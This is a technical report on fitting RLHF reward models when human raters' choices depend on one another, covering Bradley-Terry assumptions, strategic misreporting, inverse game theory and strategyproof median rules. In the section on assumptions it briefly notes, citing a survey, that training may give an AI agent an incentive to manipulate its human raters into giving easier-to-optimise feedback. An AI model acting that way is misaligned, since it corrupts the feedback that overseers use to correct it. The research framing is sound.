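# Reward learning from human feedback when raters' choices depend on one another

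## How reward models are fitted and what they assume about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores each action, and a programmer usually has to write the rule that produces it. Nobody knows how to write that rule for a task such as answering questions helpfully. Developers who use RLHF instead show people pairs of outputs, ask which one is better, and fit a function, called the reward model, that predicts their answers. The reward model then supplies the score. Researchers call the people who compare outputs labelers, annotators or workers, and this report uses "rater" for all of them.

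The usual fitting method treats every rating as a separate report of what one person prefers. But a rater may instead base an answer on a guess about what others will say, overstate a view to pull the system towards it, or judge a system that earlier ratings have already changed. The ratings then depend on the rater's situation as well as on the outputs, and the usual method has no term for that situation.

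### Compare, fit, train

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out the modern version of the method, in which a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to language models that answer general requests. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the pairwise comparisons in each ranking. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model. Researchers can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons of the latest model's outputs. Zeng,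 Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, still teach this sequence as the standard one.

Fitting needs a link between scores and choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A. Equal rewards give a one-half probability of choosing A, a difference r(A) − r(B) of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference equals the log-odds of choosing A. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each response's reward plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly.

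To fit many comparisons at once, one multiplies their probabilities. Suppose that in comparison i a rater preferred response w(i) to response l(i). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the likelihood of N such comparisons as a product:

L(r) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w(i)) − r(l(i))))), for i = 1 to N

The fitted reward model is the r that makes L as large as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A. If p is the model's probability of choosing A, the likelihood is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which peaks at p = 0.6. The fitted reward gap is therefore ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if 6 of 10 raters or 6,000 of 10,000 chose A, but the estimate is less uncertain with more raters.

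Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any choice probability, so the fitted rewards are unique only once someone fixes the value of a reference option. Ouyang and colleagues did this by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

A modest gap in reward can have a large effect in the third step. Developers usually maximise the reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. With λ = 1, a gap of 0.41 raises the odds of A against B by a factor of 1.5. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. A 60–40 split among raters becomes near-unanimity in the ideal policy's outputs, though real training stops short of that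 policy. Any error in the gap grows in the same way.

### Three assumptions in the product

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes Bradley-Terry as a useful approximation that often works well. How well it works depends on three assumptions, which are easy to confuse because they are all implicit in a single product sign.

One assumption is that labels are statistically independent given the rewards, meaning that once the rewards are known, the outcome of one comparison doesn't help predict the outcome of another. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 pairs, and the pairs were "very correlated within each labeling task". When the researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, though each pair still enters the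 loss as its own term. Statisticians often state the same assumption explicitly. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) formally assumes that human coders make their mistakes independently, and uses the coding of congressional speeches on immigration to show how the assumption can fail.

Reward models also assume that each rater answers from their own preference alone. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this assumption precise by modelling how it fails. An honest rater draws answers from the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward function, while a strategic rater uses the same model with a different reward function, chosen for its effect on the final policy. The strategic rater's labels are still independent of one another and fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, so a test of fit on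 those labels would not reveal the violation, and their statistical independence does not rule it out.

The last assumption is that the system being trained does not affect raters' answers. The repeated training loop already strains this assumption, because the current model produces the responses that raters see. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-fitting reward model generally depends on which policy generated the responses, even with unlimited honest data. The assumption fails more seriously when the system changes the raters themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the disputed risks of RLHF that training may give an agent an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

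Different settings break different assumptions:

| Setting | Assumption that fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made inside a game | Own preference alone | A move also depends on the moves a player expects from others |
| Raters who misreport to steer the policy | Own preference alone | The rater answers for effect |
| Raters who exaggerate against each other | Own preference alone | Each report allows for the reports of the others |
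| Raters paid or screened for agreement | Own preference alone; sometimes independence | Raters guess the majority answer, perhaps from a shared cue |
| People who know their choices will train an AI | Own preference alone | The rater looks ahead to what the AI will do |
| Raters who teach the system or guess its abilities | Own preference alone; no effect of the system | The answer depends on what the rater thinks the system knows or can do |
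| Systems that shape their own ratings | No effect of the system | Training changes what raters see or want |
| Public voting platforms | Own preference alone; no effect of the system | Users and developers respond to the published ranking |

The 2017 work was at the safe end of this range. Its method worked with raters who did not understand the algorithm, and a rater who does not know what effect an answer will have can do little to steer the outcome.

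### Strategic interdependence and what resembles it

Raters are strategically interdependent when one rater's best answer depends on what they expect other raters, or the system, to do. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, mention users who rate a response 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their more moderate true opinion. Suppose five people rate a response, the system takes the mean, and one of them thinks the response deserves a 7. If the other four say 5, an honest 7 gives a mean of 5.4 and a 10 gives 6. If the other four say 9, an honest 7 gives 8.6 and a 0 gives 7.2. The rater's best report therefore changes from 10 to 0 with the other ratings, even though their opinion stays the same.

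Other problems also distort ratings and can look similar in the data, the most familiar being random error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning algorithms on simulated teachers, includes teachers who choose noisily and teachers whose answers flip with a fixed probability. Such flips shrink the fitted reward gaps. If 60% of raters prefer A and a tenth of all answers flip at random, 58% of the recorded answers favour A and the fitted gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The gap keeps its sign so long as fewer than half the answers flip. Strategic answers can reverse the sign even when they are a minority, because they favour whichever option helps the rater.

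Methods that correct for rater error can misinterpret strategic answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has a latent true preference and estimates how reliably each rater reports it. Such a method would score a rater who misreports only when it benefits them as slightly unreliable. If most raters skewed their answers in the same way, the method would probably treat the skewed answers as the true preferences.

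Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a classic example in which one third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fitted model gives each pair a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, and so predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. The true figure is 33%. The prediction is wrong even though every rater answered truthfully, because a single scale cannot represent a cycle. Agreement rates also don't distinguish between error, differences in taste and efforts to match the majority. The contractors in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group whose ratings were not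 used in training agreed 77.3% of the time, but all three causes could have contributed to either number.

Other researchers study malicious corruption, in which an adversary has tampered with some fraction of the data, and look for learning rules that still work. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, which involves strategic raters. A strategic rater wants a policy that is good by the rater's own standards, and will report honestly if that helps to get one. The designer can therefore change the incentives, whereas against an adversary the designer can only limit the damage.

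Many raters also share conditions such as fatigue or distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a systematic and sustained change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. They suspect that raters under strain favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of their illustrations, raters give 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the favoured response by 15 percentage points. For an evenly matched pair, the overall share of labels picking that response rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. With λ = 0.1, that error alone raises the odds of the favoured response by a factor of 3.3 in the ideal policy.

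A million raters who judged independently, a fifth of them under strain, would produce the same 0.53, so this bias does not depend on correlation between raters. Correlation separately reduces precision. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the grouping would put error bars that are much too narrow around an already biased estimate.

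None of these figures was measured. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it. Nobody has published the correlation among RLHF raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. The audit would look for drift within a rater's session and for many raters shifting at once. Even if it found both, tired raters would not be acting on expectations about other people, so rest breaks might help where a new payment or voting rule would not.

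The players in Nash learning from human feedback and in its Stackelberg version are policies, not raters, though the names could suggest otherwise. In the Nash method, Munos and colleagues look for an equilibrium between two policies, each trained to produce the responses that a learned model of human preferences favours. In the Stackelberg version by Pásztor and colleagues, one policy answers first and the other replies to it.

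### Ratings with no preference behind them

The discussion so far assumes that a rater has a preference to report or hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded one.

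The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given two identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning there was no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

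The figure most relevant to training comes from PluriHarms, where filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 out of 100 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from the whole pool, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed 11. The inconsistent raters also scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so their inconsistency would not average out as symmetric noise would.

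To filter out inconsistent raters, the researchers took the spread of each rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the spread across prompts drawn at random from everything that person had rated. They did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. A rater who sees a real difference between a mild privacy question and a grave one therefore also scores high on this ratio, and filtering may discard some careful raters along with the careless ones. The data are also ratings on a 100-point scale, whereas RLHF mostly uses choices between two responses. The researchers think that stable preferences probably do lie behind comparisons with a clear difference in quality, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

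A defender of current practice can reply that Bradley-Terry could take extra parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a rating with no information in it should be excluded, whereas a wording effect calls for a better question, and that a developer cannot tell from one noise term which to do. For the study of strategic raters, the problem goes beyond noise. "Misreport" means a rating that differs from the rater's own preference, so a rater with no preference cannot misreport. Such raters may also be the easiest to sway, because someone who has no view of a greeting but has a reason to agree with colleagues loses nothing by guessing what they will say.

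### Measures of bias

Researchers measure the damage in several ways that cannot be converted into one another. The narrowest measure covers a single pair of responses. It is the error in the reward gap, meaning the fitted gap minus the gap that raters' own preferences would have produced. The 0.12 from strained raters is one such error, and it does not show whether the trained policy is any worse.

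For the policy, Kleine Buening and colleagues start from social welfare, the average over raters of how good the policy is by each rater's true reward. With k raters, and J_i(π) for the value of policy π to rater i,

W(π) = (1/k) × (J_1(π) + … + J_k(π))

Suboptimality is W(π*) − W(π), the welfare of the best possible policy π* minus that of the learned policy π. The approximation ratio is W(π) / W(π*), which equals 1 when the learned policy is optimal. A rater's gain from misreporting is the expected value to that rater of the policy learned from the misreport, minus that of the policy learned from honest answers, with everyone else's data held fixed. A learning rule is strategyproof if this gain is never positive, whatever the others report, and ε-strategyproof if it never exceeds some small number ε.

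Pairwise comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward, so a ratio of welfares means little until someone specifies that point. Suppose two raters value policy X at 1 and policy Y at 0, and a third values X at 0 and Y at 1. Average welfare is 2/3 under X and 1/3 under Y. If honest answers lead to X and a misreport by the third rater leads to Y, that rater gains 1, the suboptimality is 1/3, and the ratio of Y's welfare to X's is 0.5. Adding 1 to every value leaves the gain and the suboptimality unchanged but raises the ratio to 0.8.

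Regret over time is a suitable measure for systems that collect ratings in repeated rounds. In Hao and Duan's setup, the system combines the raters' reports into a predicted preference in each of T rounds, then learns which response customers preferred. Regret is the system's total squared error minus that of the single best rater, chosen in hindsight and judged on that rater's true opinions. The average regret per round stays constant if total regret grows in proportion to T, but approaches zero if it grows in proportion to the square root of T, falling tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. Measuring regret requires a right answer that arrives later, whereas measuring welfare does not. If customers and raters want different things, a system can reduce its regret to zero and still produce a policy that most of the raters dislike.

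## Inferring what people value from choices made inside a game

When the value of an option depends on what other people choose, a fitted reward gap can be badly wrong even if everyone answers honestly and without error. Econometricians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, because a firm's profit from entering a market depends on which rivals enter. They try to separate what a player values from what the player expects others to do.

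### A hunt that needs a partner

Two hunters each decide whether to join a hunt for large game or to hunt alone. Joining pays a hunter 4 if the other hunter also joins and 0 if not. Hunting alone pays 3 in either case. If the other hunter joins with probability p, joining is worth 4p on average, which is 4p − 3 more than hunting alone. Suppose that both hunters follow the logistic rule behind Bradley-Terry, applied to these expected payoffs, and that each correctly forecasts the other. Then

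p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 3)))

If both hunters expected a 50% chance of company, joining would be worth 1 less than hunting alone, and each would join with probability 27%. If they then expected 27%, the probability would fall to 13%. Repeating this step lowers it to 8%, and it eventually settles at 5.9%, the only solution of the equation.

Every hunter values a successful joint hunt at 1 more than hunting alone. An analyst who treats the hunters' choices as independent reports of preference would compute a gap of ln(0.0594/0.9406) = −2.76, and would naturally conclude that hunters like joint hunting much less than hunting alone. The fitted gap combines the hunters' preference with their forecast of whether a joint hunt will succeed.

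Suppose a developer then used this gap to train an assistant that proposes hunts. With a λ of 0.1 on the divergence penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of proposing a joint hunt by exp(−27.6), or about one in a trillion. The assistant would almost never suggest a joint hunt, even to two hunters who could rely on each other and would earn 4 each from it.

### Putting the other player back into the equation

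An analyst who knows the rules of the hunt can do better. Write v for the unknown value of a successful joint hunt. The log-odds of joining equal v × p − 3, so

v = (3 + ln(p/(1 − p))) / p = (3 − 2.7625) / 0.0594 ≈ 4

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the general form of the model used in this calculation. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and their forecasts of one another are correct. The logistic version gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the option's expected payoff against the others' actual behaviour and β is the player's precision, set to 1 in the hunt. At β = 0 players choose at random. As β grows, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. The hunt has two obvious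 Nash equilibria, one where both join and one where both hunt alone. As β rises gradually from zero, the share who join falls from 50% to 5.9% and then towards zero, so this path leads to the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs from their behaviour. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the search for payoffs under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the same search in games with many steps. If the equilibrium is Nash, payoffs of zero for everyone fit any behaviour, since nobody could gain by acting differently. The analyst has to restrict the payoffs in advance to rule out such uninformative answers. The logistic rule also helps, because zero payoffs would make hunters join half the time, so a different observed rate is evidence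 against them.

In larger games it is slow to compute an equilibrium for every candidate set of payoffs. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, avoid this with a two-step method. The analyst first estimates how often each player takes each action in given circumstances, using any standard regression. The second step fits an ordinary model of individual choice with one extra variable, which is the behaviour that the first step predicts for the other players. For firms deciding whether to enter a market, the second step is

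log-odds that a firm enters = b·x + δ × (expected number of rivals that enter)

The vector x describes the market, b is the effect of the market's features on profit, and δ is the effect of one more rival. In the hunt, b·x is −3, δ is 4, and the expected number of partners is 0.0594. The method never solves for an equilibrium, since the first step estimates the players' behaviour directly from the data.

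### What the analyst must know or vary

One observed share gives only one equation, so the analyst could solve the hunt equation for v only by already knowing that hunting alone is worth 3. If the value of hunting alone is also unknown, values of 20.8 for a joint hunt and 4 for a lone hunt together fit the 5.9% just as well.

To find both numbers, the analyst needs the partner's behaviour to vary for some reason that does not change the hunter's own payoffs. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction. Bajari and colleagues give the example of a shock to one firm's productivity, which affects a rival's profit only by changing whether the first firm enters. In the hunters' case, suppose some have a partner who joins 20% of the time and others have one who joins 80% of the time. About 10% of the first group and 55% of the second will join, which are log-odds of −2.2 and 0.2. The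 log-odds rise by 2.4 when the partner's probability rises by 0.6, so the slope is 4, and the line through the two points has an intercept of −3.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, work out how much a leader's behavior must vary to reveal what a follower values. The leader commits to a random mix of actions, and the follower sees the mix and responds with logistic noise. If the leader can observe the follower's response probabilities, the leader needs as many different mixes as it has actions, provided that no mix is a combination of the others. A partner with two actions therefore needs two mixes, as in the hunt.

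Noise in people's choices helps show how much they value each option. If a follower has one option worth 1 and another worth 0.9, whatever the leader does, a perfectly rational follower never takes the second, just as if it were worth 0.1. Wu and colleagues cite experiments that put people's precision at about 7.6 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At that precision, the follower takes the worse option 32% of the time, and an observer can infer from this frequency how small the difference is. Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, prove a related result for a platform that recommends actions to players and watches whether they comply. Under their model of noisy responses, the platform can learn each player's payoffs up to a change of scale and a shift. If players always chose their best reply, a wider range of payoffs would be consistent with their choices.

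The shift in that result can differ for each thing the other players might do. In the hunt, adding 10 to both of a hunter's payoffs whenever the partner joins gives the hunter 14 for joining and 13 for hunting alone. If the partner does not join, the payoffs are still 0 and 3. The hunter's choices stay the same because the differences between the hunter's own options have not changed, yet the partner's decision now matters far more to the hunter than the hunter's own. Choices reveal what players gain from their own moves but not what they gain from other people's moves. Social welfare depends on both, so an analyst who recovered every identifiable number perfectly could still rank two outcomes wrongly.

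The analyst also has to know the precision, β, because the log-odds equal β times the difference in payoffs. If β were really 1 in the hunt, an analyst who took it to be 1.05 would estimate v at 6.2, and one who took it to be 0.9 would estimate v at −1.2. The errors are this large because v is multiplied by 0.0594 in the equation, so solving for v magnifies any mistake about 17 times. Sampling error is magnified in the same way. If 5 of 100 hunters join, the estimate of v is 1.1, and if 7 join, it is 5.9. Even 10,000 independent choices would leave a standard error of about 0.55. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, especially where few people cooperate.

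The analyst must also assume a distribution for the noise. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in a single game in which every action has some chance of occurring, if the analyst may choose the noise distribution freely. This holds even if the noise terms for a player's different actions must be independent of one another, or if they may be correlated but must all have the same distribution. A close fit in one game is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. Haile and colleagues propose holding the noise distribution fixed across related games and testing whether behaviour changes as the model predicts.

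All these calculations also assume that players forecast correctly. If hunters wrongly expect 30% of partners to join, 14% of hunters will join, and an analyst who puts 14% into the equation will estimate v at 8.5. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) instead assume that players respond to the other player's last move, so players don't need to forecast an average. They tried this approach on synthetic games and simulated traffic. The same choices can imply different payoffs under the two assumptions, and the choices alone may not show which assumption is right.

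### Several equilibria

If the value of a successful joint hunt rises from 4 to 6, the equation p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6p − 3))) has three solutions, at about 7%, 50% and 93%. So even if hunters in two villages have identical preferences, hardly anyone might join in one and nearly everyone in the other. The independent-choice fit would give a gap of −2.58 in the first village and +2.58 in the second, as if the villagers had opposite tastes.

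The two-step method handles this if the analyst applies it to each village separately, in which case both villages give v = 6. If the analyst instead pools villages, three quarters of them at 7% and the rest at 93%, the overall share is 28.5%, which matches no village, and the method gives v = 7.3. Users of the two-step method commonly assume that all their data come from one equilibrium. Multiple equilibria complicate other approaches in a different way. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) explains that a model that leaves open which equilibrium occurs is incomplete, and ordinary maximum likelihood does not apply to it. The analyst can add a rule for choosing among equilibria, but a wrong rule will distort the estimates.

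Bajari and colleagues simulated entry games with three to five firms and chose payoffs so that a fair share of the games would have several equilibria. The three-firm games had 1.5 equilibria on average and as many as seven.

Having several equilibria can also help. An analyst who can tell the two kinds of village apart has two equations with the same payoffs but different values of p, which is enough to recover both the 6 and the 3. Bajari and colleagues suggest looking for events that move players from one equilibrium to another without changing what they value.

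### Tests on games with known payoffs

Researchers need games with known payoffs to check whether these methods recover real people's payoffs. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, used an experiment by the economists Selten and Chmura in which people played twelve games with two players and two actions each. Each of the 108 sessions ran for 200 rounds, with four players in each role. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs, estimated it from the other seven and the session's average behaviour, and repeated this for each payoff. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

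| Estimation method | Assumption about players | Root mean square error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | They favour behaviour that leaves them less regret in hindsight | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | They best-reply to a sample of the opponent's past moves | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | They pick the action that did best in a small sample of its past payoffs | 2.59 | 85% |
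| Impulse balance | They lean towards whatever would have paid more, and losses count double | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | They follow the logistic rule with correct forecasts | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | They always best-reply | 3.41 | 69% |

All four behavioural equilibrium methods, including quantal response equilibrium, had significantly lower errors than the Nash method. Quantal regret had the lowest error because it rarely made large errors, though its estimates were close to the true values less often than those of the other behavioural methods. Its lead was statistically significant only over impulse balance.

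The quantal response method was off by 2.25 points on average, about a tenth of the range, under favourable conditions. Its precision of 1.05 gave the best fit to these same twelve games when all the payoffs were known. Each game also had only one equilibrium, in which players used both of their actions, so neither multiple equilibria nor the small-p problem of the hunt could cause much error. The comparison ranks the game models but did not include a method that ignores the opponent, so it does not show how much accuracy an independent-choice fit would have lost.

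Standard quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players randomise independently of each other. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model caps how much a player could gain by deviating from each action, then selects the most evenly spread joint distribution over actions that satisfies those caps. On the same twelve human games, the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence between predicted and actual play was 0.0040 for this model and 0.0093 for the logistic model. The new model fitted best in nine of the twelve.

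Much of that gain may come from the new model's flexibility. In a game with two players and two actions each, it has four adjustable caps, more than the three numbers needed to specify the probabilities of the four outcomes, while the logistic model has one adjustable parameter. When Zhao and colleagues allowed only one common cap, the divergence was 0.0072, so about two fifths of the improvement remains when both models have a single parameter. They also fitted and scored the models on the same data with the payoffs known, which measures how well a model describes play but doesn't test whether it can recover a hidden preference.

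Correlation between people's choices would still matter to anyone trying to infer what they value. If hunters share a cue such as good weather, those who join a hunt will find company more often than the average rate of joining suggests. An analyst who uses that average in the two-step method could then overestimate the value of a joint hunt.

Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, infer payoffs from behaviour that is only roughly in equilibrium. For each candidate set of payoffs, they calculate how much every player could have gained by switching to a best reply while the others' choices stayed the same. They choose the payoffs that minimise the sum of these gains, averaged over the data. Because the sum scales with the payoffs, setting them all to zero would minimise it, so the analyst has to fix the scale, for example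 by making the unknown weights add up to one.

The new method was tested on 50 simulated markets in which 20 firms chose how much to sell. The established alternative fits the conditions under which a small change in output would not raise a firm's profit. Its prediction error rose sharply once the noise in the observed quantities passed about 5%, and additional noisy data increased the error further. The new method's predictions worsened slowly as noise increased and improved with more data.

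The new method's advantage would probably not carry over to choices between two options. Feik and colleagues prove that the two methods are identical when a player's payoff is linear in the player's own action. If someone picks A with probability q and B otherwise, their expected payoff is linear in q. The simulated firms gained from the new method because their profits were nonlinear in the quantity sold.

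### Treating other people as part of the environment

A sceptic could argue that a model of the game is unnecessary because each hunter can treat the other as part of the environment. On this view, the gap of −2.76 is correct because it equals 4p − 3, the average advantage of joining when a share p = 0.059 of partners join.

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reply into a method. For each player in turn, they hold everyone else's observed behaviour fixed and run ordinary single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from one agent's behaviour. They prove that the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium under the learned rewards. A stronger guarantee holds for one-shot games, and more generally where players cannot affect the situations that others face. If the observed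 behaviour was close to an equilibrium under the players' true rewards, new behaviour trained on the learned rewards will be too. The method needs no equilibrium solver and does not require the game to have a single equilibrium.

Fu and colleagues also tested the method where its stronger guarantee did not apply, in a simulated pursuit game where one player heads for a landmark and the other gets in the way. Under the learned behaviour, a player could gain at most 0.067 by deviating, compared with 0.011 for the original players and 41.3 for random ones. They judged this roughly equal to rival methods. However, being near an equilibrium did not guarantee the same outcome. The first player's average return fell from −3.84 to −6.50, while a method that modelled both players together kept it at −3.94.

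The shortcut fails when the other players change. Fu and colleagues show this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves and disastrous if the other driver also goes straight. The researchers recorded one driver always swerving and the other always going straight, and learned a reward for each that did not depend on the other's action. The first driver's reward favours swerving. If that driver then faces someone who swerves, going straight becomes the better choice, but the learned reward still favours swerving because the data contained no examples of the first driver's choice in that situation.

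Similarly, if a scheme guaranteed every hunter a partner, the true advantage of joining would be 4 − 3 = 1, and 73% would join, but the single-agent fit would still predict 5.9%.

Single-agent inference is therefore adequate for predicting a player's choices while everyone else behaves as before. It can also support predictions about new opponents if the data show the same player facing many different ones, or if the type of game allows payoffs to be uniquely inferred from behaviour. Fu and colleagues give common auction formats as an example of such games. These conditions rarely hold for reward models. Developers fit reward models to train a policy, and the new policy may change other people's behaviour in ways that single-agent inference cannot account for.

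### From games to ratings

The methods in this section come from work on games, markets and traffic, and none of the works discussed applies them to people's ratings of language-model outputs. Zhao and colleagues come closest to language models, with a collection of 201,600 moves by six OpenAI models, but the models are the players and nobody rates what they write. Alanqary and colleagues say that research on preference learning for AI alignment has mostly considered one algorithm and one person at a time.

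Bajari and colleagues applied their two-step method to stock analysts, who are the closest parallel to a pool of raters. They studied 12,719 recommendations made by analysts at 185 brokerage firms between 1998 and 2003, on a five-point scale from strongest to weakest. They saw two reasons why an analyst might follow other analysts. Employers judge analysts against their peers, so a bad call hurts an analyst less if everyone made it. A rating scale is also partly a convention, and an analyst who uses it differently from the others will send the wrong message, like a professor who gives average students a C when colleagues give them a B+.

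In their model, a recommendation depends on the analyst's own earnings forecast, on any banking business between the analyst's employer and the company, and on the recommendation the analyst expects from others. They concluded that this expectation was an important influence. To separate peers' influence from a shared opinion of the stock, they needed something that changed what analysts expected of one another without changing each analyst's own reasons. They used the public criticism of the industry by Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, which began around June 2001. This step is the weakest because an analyst who feared prosecution would have had a direct reason to become more cautious, whatever colleagues did, and the method would count some of that fear as peer influence.

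A developer applying the method to human feedback would need the same two things. The first is an estimate of what each rater expects the others to answer. The second is a way to change those expectations without changing the rater's own preference, such as telling some raters that their colleagues have received new instructions. A dataset of only prompts, pairs of responses and choices has neither, so a rater who prefers A looks the same as a rater who prefers B but expects everyone else to choose A.

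## Raters who misreport to steer the policy, and the median rule

The hunters' choices misled the analyst without their meaning to, because each hunter's payoff depended on a partner. A rater who cares what a trained system will do has a reason to deceive. Kleine Buening and colleagues worked out how much damage such raters can do and how much welfare is lost by making honesty their best choice. They proved that in the worst case the loss is nearly all of the achievable welfare, and described a condition under which a rule built on medians avoids most of it.

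### A reward the rater chooses to report

In their model, k raters each compare n pairs of actions, which the developer fixes in advance. Every action has d numerical features, collected in a list φ, and the developer knows them. For a chatbot's answers, the features might be length, politeness and caution. Rater i multiplies each feature by a personal weight and adds up the results:

r_i(action) = θ_i · φ(action)

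The developer has to learn only the weights θ_i. A strategic rater answers as if their weights were different but judges the resulting policy by their true weights.

Raters in this model choose weights rather than individual answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues imposed this restriction so that a rater who merely corrects random slips does not count as a manipulator. But a real rater could answer honestly on every pair except one, and perhaps no set of weights would produce that pattern. The model's honesty guarantees therefore do not cover every possible lie. The impossibility result still holds when raters can choose individual answers, because extra ways of lying only make honesty harder to secure.

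The simplest example has two raters, two features and two actions. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with true weights (1, 0), and rater 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has (3/4, 0). The learning rule picks the action with the higher average reward. Rater 1 can report honestly or claim the weights (1, −1).

| | Action a | Action b |
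|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward that rater 1 claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average with rater 1's claim | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, a wins. With the false claim, b wins, so rater 1's welfare rises from 1/2 to 3/4, rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and true average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Rater 1 loses nothing by pretending to hate the second feature, because it doesn't affect rater 1's welfare. The lie would also be hard to detect, since in a direct comparison of the two actions rater 1 would choose b 56% of the time if honest and 68% if lying.

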